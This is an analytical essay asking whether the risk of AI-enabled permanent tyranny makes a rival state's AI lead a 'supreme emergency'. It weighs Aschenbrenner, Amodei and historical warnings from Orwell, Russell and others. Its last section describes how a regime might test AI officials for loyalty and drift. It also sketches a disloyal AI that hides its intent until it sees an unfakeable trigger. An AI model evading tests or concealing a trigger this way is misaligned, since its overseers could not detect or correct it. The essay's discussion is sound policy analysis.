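# Does the risk of permanent lock-in make a rival's lead in AI an emergency?

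## What the lock-in argument says and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all tasks at least as well as a human. Some writers on AI policy argue that a state that built AGI well before the others could make its rule or its values permanent, which no state has managed before. They call this outcome lock-in. A state has an AI lead if its AI is more capable than any other state's by a gap of months or years. If these writers are right, a dictatorship with an AI lead would threaten its neighbours' borders and could also end the possibility of political change for its own people and perhaps for everyone. It might not have to win a war to do so.

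Most people accept moral limits on what a state may do to defend itself, but many also suspect that a terrible enough danger would loosen those limits. The best-known version of this idea in the ethics of war is the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency". Someone who believes in lock-in may wonder whether a rival's lead in AI is such an emergency. If it is, it might excuse measures that a state would normally rule out, such as dropping its safety margins to win the race, or sabotaging or attacking the rival's AI program.

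### The threat as its proponents describe it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the lock-in argument in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, running in billions of copies. Under the heading "The authoritarian peril", he first considers how a dictator could use it at home. Millions of AI-controlled robots could police the population, and AI systems loyal to the dictator could assess each citizen for signs of dissent, using mass surveillance and lie detection that hardly ever fails. He puts most weight on the army and the police. A single leader could control a robot force programmed for perfect obedience, leaving nobody to mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd. He writes that past dictatorships "were never permanent", but that superintelligence "could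 eliminate basically all historical threats to a dictator's rule".

This is reasoning by elimination: AI could remove what has brought dictators down, so nothing would bring them down any more. Aschenbrenner makes the argument briefly, naming coups and popular rebellions but not addressing what happens when the dictator dies. He explains more carefully what he thinks the world would lose. He says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants to keep the means of correcting mistakes. A dictator who could suppress all dissent would end that correction.

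Elsewhere in the essay, he makes a military argument that extends his case from total control inside one country to world conquest. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours and killed, by his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If AI speeds up its own development fast enough, he finds it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough. He also expects the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy used them.

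Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, makes the same two-part argument and explicitly connects the parts. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel people will be. An autocrat with such a system would escape those limits. A country with the system would also have roughly the advantage over countries without comparable AI that humans have over mice. Together, he writes, these powers create the possibility of a "global totalitarian dictatorship". The tools he fears most are swarms of autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda tailored to each person over months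 or years, and AI advice on strategy. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer as a result.

Amodei also describes a world in which several powers have comparable AI and none can conquer the others. That world could still divide into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each power would repress its own population, and people without powerful AI of their own would find their rulers very hard to overthrow.

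In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if powerful AI allows "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression", it matters all the more that the world's most powerful nations are democracies, or at least that strong protections against such repression exist. He argued that this possibility also makes a strategy more urgent, and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries through tighter export controls, and defend one another.

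Both men have a financial stake in AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner turned his essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. The fund grew to $45 billion in capital by betting, largely with borrowed money, on memory-chip and data-centre companies. In late July 2026 those shares fell and his lenders demanded more collateral. He sold most of his public portfolio to a rival fund at a discount and was left with about $10 billion. He kept a stake in Anthropic. He was due to marry Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, that same weekend. By November, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, he was looking at ways to rebuild the fund and return to trading with borrowed money.

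Amodei has a more direct financial interest. A policy that keeps advanced chips out of China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies. He concedes that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to call AI companies a danger, but he still ranks them fourth among the dangers he names. These interests don't show that either man is wrong. Aschenbrenner wrote the essay before he built a fund on it, so he may well have believed the argument before he stood to make money from it. But the two men are not independent sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

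### Supreme emergency

Armies fight under rules, the most important of which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, calls these rules the war convention. He grounds them in the rights of the people they protect, so a commander may not break them merely to win sooner or with fewer losses. He allows one exception, which he calls "supreme emergency" after a phrase Winston Churchill used in 1939 when he wanted to lay mines in neutral Norway's waters.

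Walzer's exception requires a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Defeat alone does not qualify, since a country that loses a war may only give up a strip of land, pay an indemnity or see its leaders humiliated. Those leaders will still say beforehand that their situation is desperate, and Walzer distrusts such talk. He observes that people at war seldom agree on how serious a danger is, so they argue only from how close it is. The danger he has in mind is the enslavement or massacre of a people, and he measures other threats against Nazi rule. Even then, the exception applies only once other means of fighting and winning have run out.

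His main case is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in the summer of 1940, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was Britain's only means of striking Germany. Its planes could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that one in three of the planes that attacked their target dropped its bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city. Late in 1940 Britain's leaders decided to target the cities themselves, and by early 1942 crews had orders to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories. The campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

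Walzer accepts the decision to bomb for the first two years, though with obvious reluctance. He describes it as a wager, in which a leader stakes a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an evil too large to measure. He says a leader may make that bet only after studying the case closely, taking the best advice available and looking for alternatives, and only if the fear behind it is neither hysterical nor self-serving. By July 1942, as Churchill said at the time, the Soviet and American war efforts had given Britain other ways to win, so for Walzer the exemption ended. But the bombing went on until 1945, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency was over. Walzer finds no moral reason for those deaths. He is just as strict about declaring an emergency too soon. He argues that when Britain mined Norwegian waters in April 1940, its leaders were seeking a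 quick victory rather than trying to avert a disaster.

The victims keep their rights even when the exemption applies, and a leader who overrides those rights takes on what Walzer calls "the burdens of criminality". Philosophers disagree about whether the exemption justifies the act, making it right all things considered, or only excuses it, meaning that the act was wrong but we should not blame the person who did it. The weaker reading is enough for judging the AI case, because if a rival's lead would not even excuse emergency measures, it could hardly justify them.

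Applying the doctrine to AI also stretches it. Walzer's exemption concerns how to fight a war that has already begun, whereas an air strike on a data centre in peacetime would start one. Walzer rejects preventive war, though he allows limited force short of war against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or mass murder. A reckless AI race breaks no rule of war, but it puts alignment at risk. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and if it failed, the victims could be anywhere, including at home.

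### What counts as lock-in

People use "lock-in" loosely, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it in terms of probability. Under this definition, an important feature of the world locks in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial chance afterward. Suppose that five forms of government each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the end. If some event raises one of them to 97% and leaves the other four to share the remaining 3%, the form of government has locked in, even though the result is still not certain.

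The probabilities here are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than any of us but still treats the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, as chance. An analyst can therefore be uncertain both about chance events and about what probabilities the observer would assign. For example, if she says that a regime has a 50% chance of being very stable, she may mean that she cannot tell which sort of regime it is, although the observer could.

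Under this definition, human extinction would count as lock-in, and so would a charter of basic rights that was nearly sure to last a million years. Lock-in doesn't require a dictator, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some lock-ins might be good.

The philosopher Toby Ord had defined the term differently in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. For him, lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this definition depends on whether anyone is able to make a change, which requires deciding who counts and what options they have. For example, a dictator with an obedient robot army might be able to call free elections tomorrow but be almost certain never to do it. Such a regime is plainly locked in under the probabilistic definition, but its status under Ord's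 is unclear because somebody can make the change. Ord's definition is even harder to apply if the ruler is an AI system built to dislike certain changes, since it is hard to say whether such a system is unable to make them or only unwilling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own definition avoids this problem but does not distinguish a society that rashly froze its first idea of the good from one that has reflected for centuries, stays open to argument and is simply unlikely to change its mind.

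It also matters whether lock-in fixes values or rulers. Value lock-in fixes the aims and moral views of those with power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as global only if all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range, none is likely to leave that range, and this lasts for at least millions of years. Power lock-in fixes who rules, whatever they believe or come to believe. Either can occur without the other. A dynasty that nobody can remove might persecute a religion under one ruler and adopt it under the next. Value lock-in without power lock-in could mean that parties alternate in office forever but always agree on everything important. Aschenbrenner does not separate the two. He writes that superintelligence could lock in a dictator's power, refers to value lock-in in brackets, and in the next sentence describes the Communist Party enforcing its own version of the truth.

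### Writing a claim out in full

The claim that "AI could make tyranny permanent" is too vague to be right or wrong. A testable version has to specify what stays fixed, where, for how long, and by what route. The table below gives these details for a claim about the rival's own country and for a claim about the world. The "decisive advantage" in the last row means enough superiority to overpower or coerce every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

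| | Domestic claim | Global claim |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Power: the same party or ruler governs, whatever policies it later adopts | Power over every state, and with it the range of values that anyone powerful can hold |
| Where | The rival's own territory | The whole world |
| For how long | A century or more, as long as no outside force ends it | Millions of years, or until civilisation ends |
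| By what route | Robot police, surveillance and lie detection replace the people who might have refused orders | An AI lead grows into a decisive advantage; the rival subdues other states and extends its domestic controls to them |

Between the two lies a bloc of states, which a rival might build up by exporting its surveillance systems to friendly autocrats.

Filling in the blanks turns the claims into forecasts that people can argue about. One such forecast is "If China reaches AGI a year before the United States, the Communist Party will still govern China in 2130." A much stronger one is "If China reaches AGI a year before the United States, the Communist Party will govern the whole world in 2130, and nobody will have a realistic chance of changing that for a million years." A sensible person could find the first more likely than not and the second far-fetched.

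The domestic and global claims also need different evidence. The domestic claim depends on whether machines can replace soldiers, police and informers. The global claim depends on that and on how a regime could become militarily dominant over other states. The longest time spans apply only to the global claim. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could last for millions of years, but they assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. They argue that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They also list foreign intervention among the things that have brought regimes down. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended in military defeat after 12 years. Robot police would not remove that threat, so a regime with strong neighbours could still fall, however well it controlled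 its own population.

A regime needs capable AI to run robot police, but it does not need the best AI in the world. The autocratic spheres that Amodei describes show this, because every power there represses its people and none is ahead. A rival in second place could lock in its rule at home, and a democracy's one-year lead would not by itself prevent that. Amodei argues that export controls limit how much AI a rival can run at all, and that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". This is a fair reply, but it means that the danger of lock-in within the rival's own country depends on the rival's absolute capability, while the lead matters mainly for the global claim.

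Writers tend to slide from the domestic claim to the global one by using the word "permanent" for both. They justify the word by arguing that there will be no more coups or uprisings inside a country, then apply it to a threat to foreigners. Aschenbrenner comes close to noticing this in his own argument when he allows that a Communist Party with superintelligence might behave responsibly abroad and leave other countries alone. He replies that the history of such dictators "is not pretty", and points to the party's record and its designs on a free neighbour, plainly Taiwan. Two sentences after the concession, he writes that America and its allies "risk it all". His military argument gives a reason to think that a leading state *could* conquer the world, but his only support for the claim that this one *would* is a short appeal to history and character.

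Aschenbrenner's plan suggests that he does not regard permanent dictatorship inside China as the emergency. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and rules on AI safety, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. He would hardly offer that guarantee if he thought the risk of permanent dictatorship inside China was enough to justify extreme steps.

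The time span shifts as easily as the place. In January Amodei writes of governments that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", and later in the same essay of permanently stolen freedom. Aschenbrenner asks whether democracy can survive "for the next century and beyond". A century of tyranny would outlast nearly everyone now alive, but it is about one ten-thousandth of the minimum that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set for global value lock-in. It is also hard to call the danger imminent if, as they point out, there may never be a sharp point at which lock-in happens. A regime could start by making itself safe for a few decades and use those decades to secure the next few hundred years.

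### The argument in numbered premises

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei invokes Walzer's doctrine, and neither goes so far as to argue for emergency measures. Aschenbrenner comes closer, predicting that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", but he recommends only guarding the AI laboratories against theft, building the data centres in the United States and keeping a lead of about two years. Amodei warns against the attitude that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake. He thinks much stronger action may become right one day, but says it would require better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than there was in January 2026, a condition similar to Walzer's requirement of imminence.

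So a reader who wants to get from their warnings to a supreme emergency has to add premises, some about morality and some about consequences. The full argument looks like this:

1. Advanced AI would remove the causes that ended earlier tyrannies, and this makes the threat different in kind from those that earlier generations faced.
2. With such AI, a regime could keep its power, or keep its values in force, for a very long time and perhaps for good.
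3. If a rival state gains an AI lead, there is a substantial chance that the lead will end in lock-in, in the rival's own country or across the world.
4. Permanence makes a tyranny so much worse that the prospect of one is a danger of Walzer's unusual and horrifying kind, even if the rival conquers nobody.
5. A lead for one's own side carries a much smaller risk of the same outcome.
6. The danger is imminent, ordinary means cannot avert it, and emergency measures would make lock-in less likely without bringing on something as bad.
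7. Therefore a rival's AI lead is a supreme emergency, and it excuses emergency measures.

The argument works only if "lock-in" refers to the same place throughout. If it refers to the rival's own country, it is easier to show that the rival's lead could cause lock-in, but harder to show that this would be an emergency for people who live elsewhere. If it refers to the whole world, it takes little argument to show that lock-in would be an emergency, and the forecast that the rival's lead could cause it is the harder claim to defend.

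## Comparing the claim with earlier warnings of permanent tyranny

The argument's first premise is that AI makes the threat different in kind from those earlier generations faced. Earlier generations believed something similar about their own inventions. Between 1940 and 2008, a prime minister, a novelist, three philosophers, an engineer and an economist all considered whether new technology could make tyranny harder to end, and some of them drew conclusions about war. Their exact wording matters because warning of a dark age longer than the last one is different from warning of one that never ends.

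### Churchill and Orwell

Winston Churchill spoke to the House of Commons on 18 June 1940, the day after France asked Germany for an armistice. He warned that if Britain failed, the whole world, including America, would sink into a new Dark Age, which "perverted science" would make "more sinister, and perhaps more protracted". He was describing a close, worldwide danger made worse by technology, but he did not call it permanent. He said only that it might last longer than the earlier Dark Age, which had ended. He did not explain how science would prolong it, though he had no need to in a speech meant to rally the country.

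Five years later George Orwell did offer a mechanism, in *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. The musket helped the American and French revolutions succeed because people could make it almost anywhere. The atomic bomb took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell thought those countries would probably tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and would keep it for threatening people who could not retaliate. Subject peoples would then lose all power to revolt, and the states that had the bomb could not conquer one another. He found it difficult to see what could upset this balance except slow changes in population. He wrote that the world might be heading for "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave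 empires of antiquity".

Aschenbrenner's argument has the same form as Orwell's. Orwell listed the ways tyrannies fall, argued that a new technology had closed them off, and concluded that tyranny would last. He got a good deal right, including the long "cold war", a phrase he uses in the essay. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without anyone conquering it. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that he was no more farsighted than anyone else in 1945 about what happens when a super-state collapses. His list left out the chance that a regime's own officials and soldiers would stop defending it, which nuclear weapons can't prevent. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

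His prediction about one of the three super-states has held up better. He expected an East Asian bloc dominated by China, and the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. His rule about cost also applies to AI. It implies that AI will favour despots if only two or three states can afford the most capable systems, and the opposite if anyone can copy them cheaply.

### Russell and the American monopoly

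Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, spent much of 1945 to 1948 arguing that the West should use its atomic monopoly before it ended. In a November 1945 speech to the House of Lords, reprinted in full in *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961), he predicted that Soviet bombs would be as good as American ones within a few years. The West therefore had only a short time to bargain. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. By 1947 Russell wanted a powerful alliance to tell the Soviet leaders that they could accept international control or face war.

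Scholars disagree about how warlike Russell's position was. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack and that until 1948 he expected the threat to work. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he made the threat to prevent a war. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, thinks the condition made almost no difference, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have given up only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its form of government.

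Russell's private letter to Walter Marseille of 5 May 1948 is harder to defend (Russell, 1948). By then he no longer expected the Soviet leaders to yield without war. He thought that if the Red Army overran Western Europe, the region would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He wrote that war would be "worth while" even if this happened.

Lackey reconstructs the reasoning behind these statements as a comparison of two wars. Once both sides had the bomb, a nuclear war was likely sooner or later, and it would be immensely destructive. A war fought while only one side had the bomb would be smaller. If those were the only choices, the smaller war was the lesser evil, and it had to be fought before the other side got the bomb.

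Russell is a good precedent for the closing window, but a poor one for permanence. He feared mutual destruction most if the window closed. He also feared tyranny, and in October 1945 he wrote that he would prefer atomic war to "the universal domination of a government having the evil characteristics of the Nazis". But he did not expect Soviet rule to last. Perkins quotes a talk of November 1948 in which he called the ultimate downfall of the dictatorship "certain". The lasting regime in Russell's plan was a strong international body with sole control of atomic energy, and he told the Lords, as a point in its favour, that it would be "a self-perpetuating system".

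The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. The two-sided war that Russell thought likely has not happened. Perkins observes that Russell had underestimated a further possibility, peaceful coexistence, although he had sketched something like it in 1945. The American advantage was also much smaller than Russell believed. Lackey puts the stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and no more than 50 in 1948. A 1949 report found that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, none of the American bombers completed its mission as planned.

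Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, which was among the best-kept secrets of the period. But in his letter to Marseille he reported a warning from military strategists that atomic bombs could not then keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Six months later he still told a school audience that a war fought before the Soviet Union had the bomb would end fairly swiftly in a Western victory. He was recommending an ultimatum based on a lead he could not measure. This does not prove that he was wrong about the danger, since the world may simply have been lucky.

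### Whether tyranny could be worse than extinction

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and neither could hope to win a war without heavy losses. Philosophers now debated whether it could be right to risk a war that might kill everyone rather than submit to totalitarian rule.

The early warning closest to the modern claim about global lock-in comes from the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, but the danger he described was dictatorship taking over the English-speaking democracies from within. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* quotes the passage, from his book *The Question of German Guilt*. Foreign armies had just freed Germany from Hitler. If the democracies fell too, Jaspers wrote, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation", and despotism would return with all the means of technology. He added that people cannot be enslaved forever, but called this a very distant comfort.

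Jaspers relied on a different argument in his 1958 book, *The Future of Mankind*. *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) explains that Jaspers considered totalitarianism as great a danger as the bomb because, following Hannah Arendt's analysis of Nazi and Soviet rule, he held that total rule destroys the capacity for freedom. It leaves only biological survival, which he did not think people had to preserve at the expense of everything else. They could therefore risk their lives, and even all life, for "the life that is worth living". This argument does not require the tyranny to be permanent, because if a life without freedom is not worth having, that is true even if the tyranny lasts only 20 years. Jaspers also insisted that humanity's future stays open, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in lock-in.

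The American philosopher Sidney Hook, whose quarrel with Russell began with "Foreign Policy for Survival" (*The New Leader*, 7 April 1958), came closer to arguing from permanence. In a later essay, Hook (1962) challenged the hope that people under Communist rule could resist it from within, as many Europeans had resisted Hitler. He pointed out that some countries had still been free of Hitler or fighting him, and that Communist dictatorships set up false underground groups to catch real resisters. He also argued that a Communist government that alone had nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its resisters or be destroyed, and that the townspeople would then have every reason to give them up, for the sake of the women and children.

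In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell replied that history had seen many dreadful tyrannies, and in time people had "reformed or swept away" every one of them. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could still improve it, which would be impossible in a world of corpses. He made the same argument to any Communist who would rather see humanity die than the West win. He also doubted that nuclear war could save liberty, since even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who supported such a war, expected the best outcome to be "disaster socialism". And he asked what right either side had to kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel.

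Russell had reminded Hook that the horrible reign of Genghis Khan and the admirable one of Kublai Khan were only a generation apart. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he conceded that Hook could have found plenty of contrary examples and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument". Russell, writing as Hook's opponent, also said that Hook thought a world ruled by Russia would be worse than no human race at all. Hook's own 1962 essay is less stark. In it, he is confident that an intelligent and courageous policy would avoid nuclear war, and he calls it dogmatism to predict that such a war would destroy all life.

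In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Bertrand Russell questioned whether a victorious Soviet Union could hold the whole world through satellite governments like those in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Later events supported his doubts about the Soviet Union, as Communist rule collapsed in all three countries in 1989.

This does not refute Hook, because he was writing about a Communist government with no free countries left outside it and no nuclear rival, which never came about. The actual Soviet Union had richer and freer rivals for its whole existence. The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence. It fits Hook's belief that firmness would keep the peace, but it also fits Russell's belief that both sides were gambling, since a gamble with good odds usually succeeds.

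No one ever had to choose between submission and extinction, either. The article *Quick and the Dead* (May 1958) denied that the choice was simply between war and surrender, and argued that imaginative diplomacy would achieve more than arms. By 1962 Hook himself was calling it "patently absurd" to suppose that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives.

The AI argument is a direct challenge to Russell's reply, because his confidence came from the historical record. If a new technology removed whatever had ended past tyrannies, that record would no longer be a guide. A tyranny that could never improve would also, like extinction, leave no hope of a better future, which is why Russell thought extinction was so much worse.

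### Drexler and Caplan

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer Eric Drexler applied this kind of reasoning to nanotechnology and AI together. He predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He argued that the first state to develop them could produce weapons fast enough to gain decisive military force before others could respond. He doubted that a worldwide ban would hold, so he wanted the democracies to take the lead and use it to build defences. Governments have always needed their people as workers, but with assemblers and advanced AI they would not. Drexler feared that a totalitarian state might then get rid of its own people altogether.

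*Engines of Creation* (1986) already contains most of Aschenbrenner's case, including the decisive lead, the race that democracies have to win and rulers who no longer need their subjects. Forty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, so the book's forecast remains untested.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan started from how totalitarian regimes had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China moved away from totalitarianism after Stalin and Mao died and their successors chose to relax control. Popular revolt did not bring down any of these regimes at its height. Caplan concluded that succession was their great weakness, since a leader cannot be sure that the next one will have the same zeal. He also saw free countries abroad as a threat to such regimes, because they could defeat a totalitarian state in war and their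 prosperity made its rulers doubt their own system.

To last, a totalitarian regime would therefore have to control succession and, ideally, have no outside world to contend with. Caplan thought technology could help with succession, since medicine might keep a dictator alive for far longer and genetic tests or brain scans might identify loyal successors. Under a world government there would be no outside world, and he considered such a government a greater danger than any of the technologies. So the world authority that Russell wanted as a protection against nuclear war is the institution that Caplan most feared.

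Caplan's analysis also gives reason to doubt that a lead in AI would produce permanent lock-in. A rival that was ahead in AI but still had independent neighbours would meet at most one of his two conditions, and would meet that one only if AI solved its succession problem.

### What is new in the AI version

The table compares the warnings on the points that matter for the first premise. It leaves out Jaspers, whose 1958 argument does not depend on how long tyranny lasts.

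| Warning | What technology does | How long tyranny lasts | Is a window closing? | Does the regime still need human enforcers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 1940 | Makes the new Dark Age worse, in ways he does not specify | Perhaps longer than the last Dark Age | Yes | Yes |
| Orwell, 1945 | Makes revolt hopeless and conquest impossible | Indefinitely | No | Yes |
| Russell, 1945–48 | Gives the West a few years in which to impose terms | Until the dictatorship's "certain" downfall | Yes | Yes |
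| Hook, 1962 | Lets a regime with a nuclear monopoly crush all resistance | He sets no limit | No | Yes |
| Drexler, 1986 | Wins wars quickly and replaces workers | He sets no limit | Yes | Far fewer |
| Caplan, 2008 | Keeps the leader alive or selects loyal successors | A thousand years or more | No | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner and Amodei, 2024–26 | Replaces soldiers, police and informers | Perhaps permanently | Yes | Few or none |

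Earlier warnings already included the ideas that tyranny could become permanent, that technology could make it so, and that the time to prevent it was limited. The main change, shown in the last column, is that AI might replace the people a regime depends on. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities but cannot arrest dissidents, read mail or run ministries, so every regime that had them still needed large numbers of people who might change their minds. If AI could do those people's work, it would remove this weakness, which Orwell overlooked. Drexler saw part of this in 1986, before the current debate, although he was writing about machines that did not exist.

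The other new element is that machines might preserve a ruler's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. That would solve Caplan's succession problem more completely than a long-lived dictator, who might still mellow or go mad. Whether AI could do either of these things is a technical question, but neither the bomb nor the radio offered the prospect. The proposed mechanism can therefore fairly be called "unprecedented in kind", but the warning itself has precedents, as does the feeling that only a few years are left in which to act.

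A sceptic can still point out that no tyranny on this list became permanent. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much weight that record deserves, assuming that the trials are alike and that the observer starts with no opinion. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If the six earlier warnings in the table count as six failures, the AI warning has one chance in eight of being correct.

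But most of the six warnings do not really count as failed predictions. Churchill and Hook described what would follow a defeat that never came. Drexler's assemblers do not exist, Russell did not predict permanence, and Caplan was thinking about the next thousand years. Only Orwell's warning is left, and with one failure the formula gives a chance of one in three. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is a serious estimate, but the gap between them shows how much the sceptic's case depends on what counts as a failed prediction.

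The record also has survivorship bias. If one of these warnings had come true worldwide, nobody would now be free to publish this comparison. Free observers will always find that global tyranny has never lasted, however likely it once was.

The earlier warnings are a good reason to begin with low confidence in the new claim. Intelligent people have repeatedly looked at a new technology, considered the ways tyrannies fall, and missed one. Anyone who uses the same method today could be making the same mistake. But the new claim could still be right, because it is about a regime that could use AI to replace the people it depends on. The Soviet Union could not replace such people, and it fell partly through their choices.

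## Checking whether AI could make a regime permanent

Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI would not by itself make a regime permanent. The regime could still lose a war, and the AI systems that ran it could gradually start pursuing other goals. The argument's second premise requires a regime that survives such threats for a very long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for that premise in *AGI and Lock-in*. They ask what an institution with AGI could achieve if it tried to last. The institution could be a dictatorship, a democracy or a treaty banning a weapon, since the same methods would preserve any of them. Their argument requires AGI that costs no more than a human worker, but not superintelligence.

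### Storing a ruler's aims

A regime that wants to keep its aims needs a record detailed enough to settle questions its founders never considered. Written texts are poor records of this kind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by later technology, because they wrote down too little. An AI system could hold much more detail. The founders could spend years explaining their wishes to it and testing its understanding on unusual cases, then save a copy. Centuries later, officials could run the copy, describe a new problem and ask for a ruling. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain in software, the regime could save a founder's mind and consult it in the same way.

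The saved copy is a long string of digits, and hardware errors can corrupt them. The regime can guard against this by keeping several copies and using the value that most copies have for each digit. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the regime loses the digit only if at least two are corrupted, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability is about 0.001%. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies increases, while the storage needed grows in proportion. Engineers already have more efficient error-correcting codes, and similar methods protect calculations as well as storage.

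The calculation assumes that errors affect each copy independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would have to spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because they could fill the sky with dust and kill the plants that people and animals eat, but machines running on nuclear power would not need plants.

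### Replacing officials and catching drift

The regime also needs AI systems that will act on the stored aims, so it must solve the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody has solved it, but they argue that lock-in requires only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant regime could also ban unaligned AI. Without that competition, it could use slow and expensive safety methods, such as studying a system's internal workings piece by piece. Small errors might not matter either. A system enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge a few borderline cases and still stop every serious violation.

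Even a well-aligned AI's aims might drift. An AI that governs has to keep learning, and if its aims are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change them. Error correction can't prevent this because it repairs hardware errors, and the aims could change even if the hardware processed new information correctly.

A regime might have an AI general that has commanded a border army for ten years. Under the methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system, without those ten years of learning, and have it review the general's orders. It could put copies of the general through simulated crises, including an invitation to join a coup, and inspect their internal computations for signs that they were trying to tell whether the crisis was a test. Before a major decision, it could brief many fresh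 copies in different ways and take a majority vote. It could reset systems with simpler jobs to a tested state every day.

Majority votes remove only random drift. If a new argument persuades every copy, they will all vote the wrong way. A sufficiently cautious regime could keep such arguments from its systems, in the extreme case by halting philosophy and technological progress altogether. Testing could also miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal its testers can't fake. For example, the system might plan to rebel only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could check the factors with a single multiplication, but the testers couldn't find them and so could never stage that test. The regime would have to rely on supervision and on reading the system's internal workings.

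### Suppressing challengers

The people the regime rules could still threaten it. As an extreme case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a loyal AI system watching each person constantly. They note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people would have cost about $88,000 per person per year, or more than $120 trillion in total, which is more than the world's economic output that year. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI could make a society much richer. They also doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

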